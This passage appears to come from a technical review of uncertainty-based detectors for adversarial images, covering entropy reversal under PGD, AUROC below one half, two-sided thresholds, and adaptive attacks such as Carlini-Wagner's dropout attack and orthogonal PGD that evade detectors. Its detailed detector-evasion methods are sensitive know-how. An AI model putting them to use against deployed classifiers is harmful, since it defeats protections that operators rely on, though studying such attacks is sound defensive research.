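Under PGD, the attacked network's entropy fell below its level on clean pictures, so a detector that flags high entropy did worse than chance. The averaged model's entropy still rose, but only slightly. This time the epistemic measures did best. The only other measure that failed to beat chance compared the attacked network's prediction with that of just one other network, so it also depended heavily on the attacked network.

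The entropy path explains much of why stronger attacks can make the model more certain. The table below gives the true-class probability from each of the ten two-class networks in an invented ensemble.

| Situation | Entropy of the attacked network | Averaged-model entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture: all ten give 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
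| Attack ends just past the boundary: all ten give 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Attack goes far past it: attacked network gives 0.001, eight give 0.02, one still gives 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.355 | 0.089 | 0.266 |
| As in the row above, but the last network also gives 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.002 |

The second row resembles FGSM. Each network is unsure, so entropy is high everywhere, but the networks disagree little, so mutual information is low. In the third row, which resembles PGD, nearly all the networks are confident, and expected entropy is slightly lower than on the clean picture. A single network that disagrees raises the averaged-model entropy to more than three times its clean value, and all of that increase comes from disagreement. Averaging preserved some signal in the experiment because the attack had gradients from only one network and could not directly make the other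 nine agree with it. When others did agree, it was because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The real effect was much weaker than in the third row, since the averaged model's entropy rose only slightly. Presumably the attack fooled every model in the ensemble on many pictures, as in the last row, leaving no disagreement to detect, while one or two models still disagreed on enough other pictures to shift the distribution.

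### Attacking the average instead

Schweighofer and colleagues noted that an attacker could target the averaged prediction directly, though this would take more computation. They expected relatively similar results because adversarial examples transfer well between networks of similar architecture, but they did not run the attack.

Their own PGD result makes this expectation doubtful. If the attack on one network had transferred completely to the others, the averaged model's entropy would have fallen along with the single network's. It rose instead, so transfer was only partial. The surviving signal came from the part that didn't transfer, which is the part an attack on the averaged model targets.

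The averaged true-class probability is the mean of ten networks' probabilities, none of which can be negative. To lower the average to 0.001, the attack must lower their sum to 0.01, so no network can give the true class more than 0.01. If one network still gave it 0.98, the average would be at least 0.098 and the loss at most 2.3, so the attack can raise the loss most by lowering that network's probability. With two classes, an average of 0.001 also means that the averaged model's entropy is 0.008 nats, and the mutual information can't exceed that.

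An untargeted attack needs every network to be wrong, but not in the same way, so with ten classes the networks can still disagree. If five networks classify a cat as a dog and the other five classify it as a deer, each with probability 0.999, the entropy of the averaged prediction is about 0.70 nats, nearly all of it mutual information. A targeted attack on the average prevents this disagreement, because it can only succeed by moving every network towards the same class.

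None of this guarantees that the attacker can reach such a point within 8/255. A change that confidently fools one network is easier to find than a change that fools ten. Evidence from transferring attacks between networks suggests that they share many of the directions that fool them, at least when the attack can make large changes. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, used PGD to make attacked pictures on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, then showed them to a network of the same design that had trained partly on attacked pictures. The second network's accuracy fell from about 90% to 9.5%. But the attack could change each picture by an L2 distance of up to 7.0, roughly four times the most that 8/255 allows on a picture of that size, and low accuracy doesn't by itself imply high confidence.

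So the expectation is probably right that whichever prediction the attacker targets becomes overconfident, but it is probably wrong about the ensemble measures. Those measures should lose most of the advantage they had under PGD. In Feng and colleagues' corrected rerun of the cats-and-dogs test, mutual information gave no useful signal under an accuracy-only PGD attack. This suggests the same, though the test used dropout instead of separately trained networks.

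### An AUROC below one half

When attacks lower the score, the AUROC falls below 0.5. Suppose four clean pictures have entropies of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25, and four adversarial pictures have entropies of 0.05, 0.01, 0.15 and 0.02. The adversarial picture has the higher entropy in only one of the 16 possible adversarial-clean pairs, 0.15 against 0.10, so the AUROC is 1/16, or 0.0625.

No threshold separates the attacks from the clean pictures. At 0.22, the detector flags two clean pictures and no attacks. To catch the attack at 0.15, it has to flag three of the four clean pictures, and to catch any other attack it has to flag all four. An operator who saw frequent false alarms might conclude that the threshold was too low, but raising it would make the detector miss even the attack at 0.15.

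Yet the score separates the two groups very well, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector assumes. If low entropy triggers the alarm instead, the same eight numbers give 15/16, or 0.9375. When Schweighofer and colleagues reversed the test in this way on their PGD pictures, single-model entropy went from one of the two worst measures to the best. They pointed out that this relied on knowing in advance that the attack had made the network overconfident.

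A low AUROC and a high one can therefore come from the same underlying separation. A study that averages the AUROC over attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it may report a value close to 0.5, making the score seem unresponsive to attacks even if it responds strongly to every one of them.

### Density scores can reverse too

The problem isn't confined to entropy. It also affects Feinman and colleagues' density estimate, which is

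$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *h* is the output of the last hidden layer, *X*ₜ is the set of training pictures from the predicted class *t*, and *σ* sets how quickly a training picture's contribution fades with distance. A low score triggers the alarm.

Carlini and Wagner found the closest adversarial example to each CIFAR-10 test picture, and in 80% of cases it scored higher than the original. The score compares a picture with the training pictures of its predicted class, which changes during an attack. The altered picture therefore usually sat closer to the training pictures of the wrong class than the original had to those of its own. They concluded that the defence could not work on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who did not know about it. It did detect the same attack on MNIST.

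The entropy path doesn't explain this reversal, because the attack was designed to find the smallest change and didn't need to move a picture far past the boundary. It seems that a picture can lie near the boundary and still be among the wrong class's training pictures, at least in the last hidden layer's representation. Feinman and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where density fell for almost every picture under the longer version of BIM. The two tests used different networks and attacks, and either could explain the difference. The 80% comes from comparing each picture with its own original, so it can't be converted into an AUROC.

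### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In most recent studies of image classifiers, iterative attacks lower uncertainty, or at least return it to normal. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) grouped images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by predictive entropy and measured the error rate in each group. The error rate rose with entropy for clean images, but for images attacked with PGD it was high even in the groups with the lowest entropy.

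They then compared attacks, including FGSM, PGD, the momentum iterative method, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks), at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Most attacks produced low entropy, and those that reached a higher loss tended to produce lower entropy. DeepFool reached a lower loss and left entropy higher, as its stopping rule would suggest.

Part of that correlation is built in. In a two-class problem, once an input is past the decision boundary, raising the loss always lowers the entropy. The results with 10 and 100 classes are more informative, because there a high loss could have gone with probability spread thinly over many wrong answers. On CIFAR-100 the entropy could in principle have stayed near its maximum of 4.6 nats, but the attacks tended to concentrate the probability. The error rates show only that low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct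 answer under attack. This is a weaker claim than a reversal, in which attacked pictures score lower than clean ones, but a detector can also fail when the two score the same.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports this milder failure in tests of an entropy score that reflects how stable a classification is. Of the nine attacks tested, four iterative methods (BIM, PGD and two related ones) produced scores distributed much like those of clean images, and they evaded the detector better than the other five.

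*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that a different kind of attack lowers entropy instead of raising it. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every picture, in this case to make the network return a chosen class. The researchers measured entropy at each layer inside the network instead of at the output. In the middle layers, some attacked pictures had lower entropy than clean ones, but the two groups overlapped. In the deep layers, the attacked pictures had abnormally low entropy and were clearly separated from the clean ones. The entropy of the attacked pictures closely followed that of the pattern fed in by itself, so the pattern appears to have overwhelmed the picture's own content.

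Attacks don't always make the model more certain. In MNIST examples from *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an attack on an undefended Bayesian classifier spread its probability over more classes, which can happen whenever no single wrong class becomes much more likely than the others. In the experiments in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attacks that targeted entropy itself raised it more easily than they lowered it, although the attempts to lower it used images of unfamiliar letters instead of digits.

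Zou and colleagues examined the mechanism most directly by training the same six-layer network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. They used ordinary training and reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class partly at random and receives a reward if the pick is correct. When they attacked the ordinary network with PGD, the gradients at consecutive steps pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The attack could therefore keep moving the same way, past the decision boundary and into a region where the network was confidently wrong. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other, and the gradients were about a sixth as large. Accuracy under PGD was 5.0% for the ordinary network and 55.8% for the reinforcement-learning network. The reinforcement-learning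 network's entropy also stayed higher, even on the images it got wrong.

That higher entropy is not a better warning signal, because a network that is less sure of everything also scores higher on clean pictures, and the defender would have to raise the threshold to match. The entropy also seems to reflect PGD's difficulty in making progress more than any safety in the network. Against a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, the advantage almost vanished, with accuracies of 15.4% and 16.7%. When Zou and colleagues made the pictures on the ordinary network and transferred them, the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy dropped to 8.3%. Pictures that fooled this network existed within the budget, but PGD had failed to find them using the network's own gradients.

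## Why reversing the test or flagging both extremes does not repair it

Strong attacks often push a network's entropy below its level on clean inputs, so a defender might flag low entropy instead of high, flag both, or add a second score that remains informative when uncertainty is not. These changes catch attacks that the original test misses. An attacker can still get around each of them, though some take more effort than others.

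### Flagging low uncertainty

The reversed test did well in Schweighofer and colleagues' PGD experiment, but they concluded that it can't provide a robust defence because it depends on information about how the attack affected the network. A deployed detector doesn't have this information, since it receives an image without any record of how it was made.

Reversing a score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so it improves detection of attacks that lower entropy only by worsening detection of attacks that raise it. FGSM raised entropy in the same study, so the reversed test would have rated its pictures as safer than clean ones. Feinman and colleagues found that BIM usually raises uncertainty if it stops at the first misclassification, so an attacker already using BIM can usually evade the reversed test by stopping there. Stopping early also takes a smaller change to the picture.

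A defender who flags low entropy and accepts a 1% false positive rate would reject the 1% of clean images with the lowest entropy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, error rates were lowest on the clean images with the lowest entropy. With two classes, a clean image with a probability of 0.999 for the right class has an entropy of 0.008 nats, and so does an attacked image with 0.999 for the wrong class, so no entropy threshold can separate them.

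Schweighofer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker could limit how far the entropy moves from its value on the clean picture, which would make the reversed test useless. The same limit would defeat a test that flags both extremes.

### Flagging both extremes

A two-sided test accepts an input only if its score lies between a lower and an upper threshold. A detector in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) is effectively two-sided because it fits a normal distribution to the uncertainty of 1,000 clean examples and flags any new input whose uncertainty would be improbable under that distribution. The PGD attacks in the study tended to raise uncertainty in every model, so the results provide little evidence of how well the detector catches attacks that lower it.

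A detector that flags both extremes may never flag an input for low entropy, because entropy can't fall below zero. Suppose clean entropies average 0.10 nats with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the detector flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average. The lower threshold is then −0.06, which no input can reach. A defender can avoid this by setting the lower threshold at a percentile of the clean scores, such as the 1st. If another 1% of clean scores fall above the upper threshold, the false positive rate is 2%.

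The two-sided test should catch many attacks by people who don't know about it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observed that most existing attacks produce pictures that are either abnormally close to the decision boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence. But they added that an attacker who knows the defence can make pictures that are neither. For a single network and a single continuous score such as entropy, such pictures provably exist under fairly mild conditions.

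### Why a wrong answer with normal entropy exists

Suppose the network classifies a clean picture *x* correctly with entropy *h* below ln 2 (0.693 nats). Suppose also that the attacker has found a picture *x′* within the budget that the network assigns to a wrong class *t* with entropy below *h*. The straight line from *x* to *x′* consists of gradual blends of the two pictures. Each blend changes every pixel of *x* by the same fraction of the full change, so it is also within the budget.

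Somewhere on this line the network's answer changes to *t* for the last time. At that point *t* ties with another class for the highest probability, so neither can have more than one half. Entropy is an average of −ln *p*ₖ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, and none of these terms can be smaller than the one for the most probable class. Therefore

$$H(p) \ \ge\ -\ln \max_k p_k \ \ge\ \ln 2$$

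From there to *x′*, the network classifies every picture as *t*, while the entropy goes from at least 0.693 to below *h*. Entropy changes continuously with the picture, so at least one picture on this stretch has an entropy of exactly *h*, and the network gets it wrong. Any rule that uses only the entropy and accepts the clean picture must also accept this one, wherever the defender puts the thresholds.

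For example, take a two-class network in which the wrong class's logit lead rises steadily along the line:

| Distance from *x* to *x′* | Wrong class's logit lead | Probability of the wrong class | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean picture) | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 24% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 48% | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.008 |

The clean picture has a probability of 0.90 for the true class, and the picture at 48% has 0.90 for the wrong class. Their entropies are equal because entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) makes a similar point about confidence. A standard network may give its answer a probability of 0.95 on both clean and attacked pictures. The probability of the *true* class would separate them, since it is 0.95 on the clean pictures and less than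 0.05 on the attacked ones, but a detector can't use it without knowing the true class.

The required lead of 2.2 is ln 9, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. The attacker can aim for this lead by setting *κ* = 2.2 in the Carlini-Wagner attack. With more than two classes, the lead over the runner-up does not determine the entropy. In a ten-class problem, if all nine other classes trail the target by 2.2, the target's probability is only 0.5 and the entropy is 1.79 nats. The attacker would have to try larger values of *κ* and check the entropy of each result.

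The two-sided test does force the attacker to make a larger change. In the table, matching the clean entropy takes twice the change needed to cross the boundary. The extra change is proportionally smaller for a clean picture that starts further from the boundary, because the attacker only has to reach the accepted range, not the picture's own entropy. With an upper threshold of 0.325 nats, an attacker starting from a lead of −6.9 must raise the lead by 9.1 instead of 6.9, about a third more. The accepted range is also wide, since with a lower threshold of 0.01 nats, any lead between 2.2 and about 6.6 passes. Logits in real networks don't rise so steadily, so these ratios are only illustrative.

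### When the argument fails

The argument requires a confident wrong answer within the attacker's budget. If every wrong answer within the budget has high entropy, an ordinary upper threshold will catch them all. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) states that a detector that rejects inputs by score can withstand an attacker who knows the rejection rule only if the network has consistently low confidence around clean inputs, so that high-confidence adversarial examples are impossible. Schweighofer and colleagues' PGD results show that ordinary networks don't meet this condition at common budgets.

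The clean entropy also has to be below ln 2. With two classes it always is, except at an exact tie, but with ten classes a clean picture might have an entropy of 1.2 nats while the entropy at the boundary is 0.7. The line might then contain no exact match. The lack of a match gives the defender little protection, because an upper threshold high enough to accept the clean picture would also accept many pictures at or just past the boundary. The attacker can also raise the entropy on purpose by strengthening several classes at once. Three classes that share the probability equally give an entropy of 1.10 nats. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) describes an attack of this kind. Starting from a photograph that a network classified as an apple with 0.95 confidence, the attack produced versions with higher class activations but lower confidence.

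The proof also applies to the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction, which is at least ln 2 wherever two classes tie in the average. But *x′* must then make the average confidently wrong, which is harder than fooling one network. The proof does not cover mutual information or dropout variance, because both can be zero at the boundary if every model gives the same even split. An attacker may still find pictures with normal values of these scores.

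### A detector designed for both extremes

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) proposed a detector that checks for each extreme separately. One check adds random noise to the picture and flags it if the prediction changes too much, which tends to happen near a decision boundary. The other counts the steps an attack needs to change the prediction and flags the picture if the count is too high, which suggests that the picture is unusually far from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked this detector.

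Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to make a picture that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then ran a binary search along the line between it and the original. They moved closer to the decision boundary when a picture was too far from it, and backed away when noise changed the prediction too much. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked pictures.

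This attack resembles the path argument, but that argument applies to a single score. The detector used two checks, so the line was not guaranteed to contain a picture that passed both. When a picture failed both checks, Tramèr and colleagues started again from a new attacked picture. They also found that the step-counting check used a nonstandard version of PGD, and they thought the standard version would probably have made the detector more effective. Their attack therefore defeated the detector as its designers built it, but a better implementation might have resisted for longer.

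### Adding closeness to the predicted class

In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) kept the uncertainty scores and added another score meant for the cases where those fail. They attacked a sample image with BIM at increasing perturbation budgets and saw uncertainty peak around the point where the predicted class changed, then fall as the network's confidence in the wrong class rose. They called the two ranges the low-confidence and high-confidence intervals.

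For the high-confidence interval, they trained a second network on the main network's last-hidden-layer activations for clean, noisy and BIM-attacked pictures, all labelled with their original class. The closeness score is the probability that this second network gives to the class the main network predicted. If the main network classifies an attacked 7 as a 3 but the second network still classifies the activations as those of a 7, the score for "3" is low and the picture is suspect.

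They then fitted a logistic regression to five measures: closeness, the entropy of the averaged prediction over 50 dropout passes, an epistemic and an aleatoric variance, and the ratio of those variances. These are some of the AUROCs they reported:

| Dataset and attack | Budget | Entropy | Closeness | All five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
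| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), BIM | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

On MNIST the measures complement each other as intended, with entropy more useful at the smaller budget and closeness at the larger one. The weak FGSM result may partly reflect failed attacks. Tuna and colleagues explain that when an attack rarely changes the network's answer, the two networks usually give the same answer, so closeness separates pictures poorly.

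The entropy figure of 0.95 for BIM on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. A logistic regression can learn that low entropy indicates an attack, so if they fitted one to each measure separately, we couldn't tell from a high AUROC whether the attack had raised or lowered entropy. Their Fashion-MNIST results are weak evidence of this problem. At a budget of 0.12, the ratio of variances scored 0.33 against BIM and 0.69 against PGD, almost equally far below and above the chance level of 0.5, although the two attacks are nearly the same.

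The regression and the closeness network both learned from examples of attacked pictures. The high AUROCs show that the five measures separate these standard attacks from clean and noisy pictures. Tuna and colleagues did not report any attack that targeted the detector.

### What an attacker would have to match

The path argument doesn't rule out a combined detector like this one. It works for entropy alone because entropy is high at the boundary and low deep inside the wrong class, so it must pass through normal values in between. With closeness added, the detector can flag both ends of the path, since entropy is high near the boundary and the second network can disagree with the first deep inside the wrong class. The combined score can then stay above the threshold along the whole path. Even if each measure is normal somewhere on the path, they may not both be normal at the same point.

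But the attacker doesn't have to stay on the line. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 adjustable values, so holding the entropy fixed still leaves thousands of directions in which to move, and some of them may improve closeness. Whether any leads to an acceptable picture within the budget depends on the networks, and only experiments can settle it. To get past every measure in Tuna and colleagues' detector, one altered picture would have to meet all of these conditions:

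- the main network assigns it to a wrong class;
- the change stays within the budget;
- its entropy, variances and variance ratio are normal for clean pictures, despite the random dropout;
- the second network also gives the wrong class a high probability.

The logistic regression makes this somewhat easier because it adds the measures together, so an unusually good value on one can offset a poor value on another. A stricter detector, such as the one in *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), flags a picture if it fails any of several checks. The attacker then has to pass them all, but false alarms add up. Three checks that each flag 1% of clean pictures may together flag up to 3%.

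There is some evidence that evading one measure can make an attack easier to catch with another. *SafetyNet* (2017) combined a detector of abnormal activations inside the network with a check on the network's confidence. Confidently misclassified pictures tended to have more abnormal activations. Attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the activation detector produced less confident wrong answers, so rejecting low-confidence answers caught many more of these attacks while rejecting few clean pictures.

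When all the measures come from the same outputs, though, an attacker can make them all look normal at once. *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence by Roth and colleagues, compared a picture's logits with and without added noise. Its test reacted both to pictures near the boundary, whose logits change under noise, and to pictures with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues made the logits of an attacked picture resemble those of a clean picture from another class, so any score computed from the logits alone would be close to normal. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the pictures, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also required the resemblance to hold under noise, the detector caught none.

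Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently reached nearly the same result by making the logits of attacked pictures match the average logits of clean pictures in the target class. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught at most 2.2% of the attacked pictures, so it flagged them less often than clean ones. This makes sense because the attack pushes logits toward the average, while those of clean pictures vary around it. A neural network trained to detect attacks from the same logits caught at most 1.6%.

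Matching logits doesn't necessarily match a score such as closeness, which uses an earlier layer. The attacker would have to imitate a clean picture at that layer instead, and Tramèr and colleagues report that this defeats many detectors. Such imitation is much harder on networks trained on attacked pictures. Tramèr and colleagues thought their logit-matching attack would probably fail if Roth and colleagues' detector used such a network, because small changes to a picture can't easily make the network's outputs resemble those for another class.

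## How an attacker who knows the detector adds a constraint

Tramèr and colleagues evaded a detector by making an attacked picture imitate all the logits of a clean one. Most uncertainty detectors demand much less than that. They compare one score with a threshold, so a perfect-knowledge attacker needs a perturbation *δ* that meets three conditions:

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad C(x+\delta) = t, \qquad U(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

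where *C* is the class the network returns and *t* is the wrong class the attacker wants. An untargeted attacker only needs *C*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*. An attacker without a fixed budget drops the first condition and looks for the smallest *δ* that meets the other two.

PGD keeps a picture within the budget by clipping each pixel, and it uses the class condition as its objective. This leaves no direct way to enforce the limit on the score, because the pictures with *U* ≤ *τ* form an irregular region and there is no simple formula for moving a picture back into it. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason why detectors are harder to attack than plain classifiers, and why most attackers resort to adding the class and score goals together.

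### Adding the goals together

The simplest combination is a weighted penalty:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, t) + \lambda\, U(x+\delta)$$

If *λ* is too small, the network misclassifies the picture but the detector flags it, and if *λ* is too large, the detector accepts the picture but the network still classifies it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack has used part of its perturbation budget to push one condition far past its threshold while the other remains unmet. A suitable *λ* differs from picture to picture, and sometimes no single value works both at the start of the attack and at the end.

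The two-class entropy path shows how this can happen. Let *z* be the wrong class's logit lead and *q* its probability, and let the score be entropy. The slope of the combined objective is then

$$\frac{d(L+\lambda H)}{dz} = -(1-q)\,(1+\lambda z q)$$

Entropy rises as the picture approaches the decision boundary, so before the boundary, raising *z* increases the entropy term while lowering the other term. Suppose the attack starts at *z* = −3.9, where the true class has a probability of 0.98. With *λ* = 3 the slope stays negative throughout, and gradient descent moves the picture across the boundary. With *λ* = 5 the slope changes sign at about *z* = −2.4 and the attack stalls. The true class still has a probability of 0.92 there, and the entropy is 0.29 nats. A detector with a threshold of 0.325 would accept the picture, but the attack has failed because the picture is still classified correctly.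 Beyond the boundary, raising *z* lowers both terms.

A hinge removes some of the waste. It replaces the score with

$$\max\big(U(x+\delta) - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

which is zero once the detector would accept the picture, so the attack stops working on a condition it already meets. Carlini and Wagner used a hinge against Feinman and colleagues' density detector. It penalised a picture only while its density was below the median for training pictures.

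The hinge still needs a weight, and it doesn't prevent the stall. With a weight of 5 and a threshold of 0.325, the penalty is zero until *z* reaches −2.2, then becomes positive and pushes the picture back. A hinge also tends to leave the score just under the threshold. If the score varies from run to run, as it does with dropout, it can then cross the threshold on another run, so an attacker would normally aim somewhat below *τ*.

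Splitting the attack into two stages avoids the stall. Carlini and Wagner first ran their ordinary attack, ignoring the detector, and then started a second attack, which included the hinge, from the result. This also let them choose a different weight for each stage. In the two-class example, the first stage crosses the boundary, and the second begins where the two goals no longer conflict. The attack succeeded against the density detector on MNIST, but the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. Feng and colleagues later used two stages against Bayesian networks.

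The first stage of this approach ignores the score, so with a fixed budget it may end at an image from which the second stage can't reach an acceptable one, even if one exists elsewhere. For scores other than entropy, lowering the score may also move the image back into its correct class.

### Steps that do not undo each other

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped the weight. At each step, their selective attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss if the network doesn't yet return *t* for the current picture, and the gradient of the detector's score if it does. The attack therefore never works on a condition that already holds, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is a thousand times larger than the other.

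It can go in circles, however. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step on the score undoes the previous step on the class. The orthogonal version of the attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. If *a* is the direction that most quickly makes the target class likelier and *b* the direction that most quickly lowers the score, the step is

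$$
\begin{cases}
a - \dfrac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b & \text{if } C(x') \ne t\\[2ex]
b - \dfrac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|^2}\, a & \text{if } C(x') = t
\end{cases}
$$

For example, a picture might have only two pixels, with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 along *a* moves the picture 0.8 units in the wrong direction for the score. Removing the component along *b* leaves (0.36, 0.48), which doesn't change the score if the step is small. Rescaled to length 1, this step becomes (0.6, 0.8) and still makes 60% as much progress on the class as the original.

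This works only if there is a direction that helps one goal without harming the other. A single two-class network scored by entropy has no such direction, because both the loss and the entropy depend on the picture only through *z*. Their gradients therefore lie along the same line, and removing the shared component leaves nothing. The selective attack still works in that case. It raises the loss until the answer changes, then lowers the entropy, which moves the picture further in the same direction. With more classes or several networks, the gradients usually lie along different lines, so the orthogonal step can work.

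Bryniarski and colleagues tested both versions on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. They chose the target classes at random and counted an attack as successful if the network returned the target and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, accepted the picture. These are the results for a very small L∞ budget of 0.01:

| Detector | What it examines | Attack success in the original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
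|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity to patterns planted in the network during training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations in hidden layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Differences between the predictions of two related networks | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

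At a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, every version of the attack that Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The first three detectors ran on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet. They replaced the last detector's final classifier with a neural network that they could differentiate, so that row tests the pixel statistics more than the exact published detector.

None of the four detectors computes predictive uncertainty in the usual sense. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector comes closest, since it relies on disagreement between two networks, and the attacks defeated it almost completely. Against Dense Layer Analysis, the more sophisticated orthogonal attack did less than half as well as the simpler one, so a researcher who had tried only the orthogonal attack at this budget would have thought the detector stopped most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against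 applying their method blindly because an attack has to suit the detector.

### Carlini and Wagner against dropout

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout by far the most effective of the ten detection methods they tested. When the attacker didn't know about it, it caught most adversarial pictures, including 96% of those from FGSM and JSMA on MNIST. (That figure sometimes appears with the wrong dataset. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, place the 96% on CIFAR-10, and they also write that the detector rejects pictures whose variance is below the threshold, when it rejects those above it.)

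Carlini and Wagner began with an approach that had already worked on other detectors. They treated "adversarial" as an additional class, alongside the *N* real ones, and gave it a logit that depends on the score:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

When *U* is above *τ*, this logit exceeds all the others and the combined model outputs "adversarial"; when *U* is below *τ*, it returns the same class as the original network. An attacker can run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on *G* as if it were a single classifier, because any input that *G* assigns to the target class fools both the network and the detector. Against a detector that was a separate neural network, an attack using a similar construction succeeded every time on MNIST, with a mean distortion of 2.31 instead of 2.05.

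Against dropout it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the pictures.

Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to how much the scale of the variance score changes during an attack. Their attack uses a constant *c* to balance the size of the change to the input against the loss, and the best *c* is roughly the reciprocal of the loss's gradient. A fixed *c* works if the gradient stays about the same size throughout the attack. Logits usually vary by no more than a factor of ten, but the variance score is computed from probabilities and can fall from a few hundredths near the decision boundary to below a millionth deep inside a class. Any *c* that suits one stage of the attack is therefore wrong by orders of magnitude at another.

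The extra class also gives the attack little room for progress, because its logit can fall only slightly below the highest real-class logit. Suppose that highest logit is 10. A picture with a score of 0.03 is well over the threshold, but its "adversarial" logit is 10.1 and leads by only 0.1. Lowering the score to zero brings that logit down to 9.8, so it never trails by more than 0.2, while a real class can easily trail by several units.

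So they gave up on combining the two models and changed the loss. They drew *K* random selections of units to switch off and kept each selection fixed, which gave *K* ordinary networks with logits *Z*₁ to *Z*_K. Then they asked for a single picture that all of them would assign to the target class:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

This objective uses only logits, without a variance term or threshold, so its scale stays manageable. Attacks using it fooled the defence 98% of the time.

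### Why agreement is enough

Carlini and Wagner reasoned that if every pass returns nearly the same prediction, the variance has to be small. One can say how small. Suppose that every pass gives the target class a probability of at least 1 − *η*. The other classes then share at most *η*, and each prediction lies within a squared distance of 2*η*² from the prediction that gives the target a probability of 1. The variance score is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own mean, and the mean is the point for which that average is smallest. Therefore

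$$U(x') \le 2\eta^2$$

If every pass gives the wrong class a probability of at least 0.9, then *η* is at most 0.1 and the score is at most 0.02, the threshold Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST. If every pass gives it at least 0.99, the score is at most 0.0002.

Agreement on the class alone would not guarantee this, because the passes could still give it different probabilities. The attacker can limit these differences by raising *κ*. With ten classes, a lead of at least 4.4 over every other class ensures a probability of at least 0.9. Even at a smaller *κ*, a picture that meets the constraint on the hardest to fool of the *K* networks will usually be well past the boundary in the rest.

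The detector will draw new ones, so a perturbation that works only on the *K* selections the attacker sampled would fail. Raising *K* makes this failure less likely.

As Ledda and colleagues point out, the variance falls only after the wrong class has overtaken the others in all the passes. An attack allowed too small a change can stop before that point, with a wrong answer and more variance than the clean picture had. This is another reason evading the detector takes a larger change than fooling the network.

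### What it cost, and what transferred

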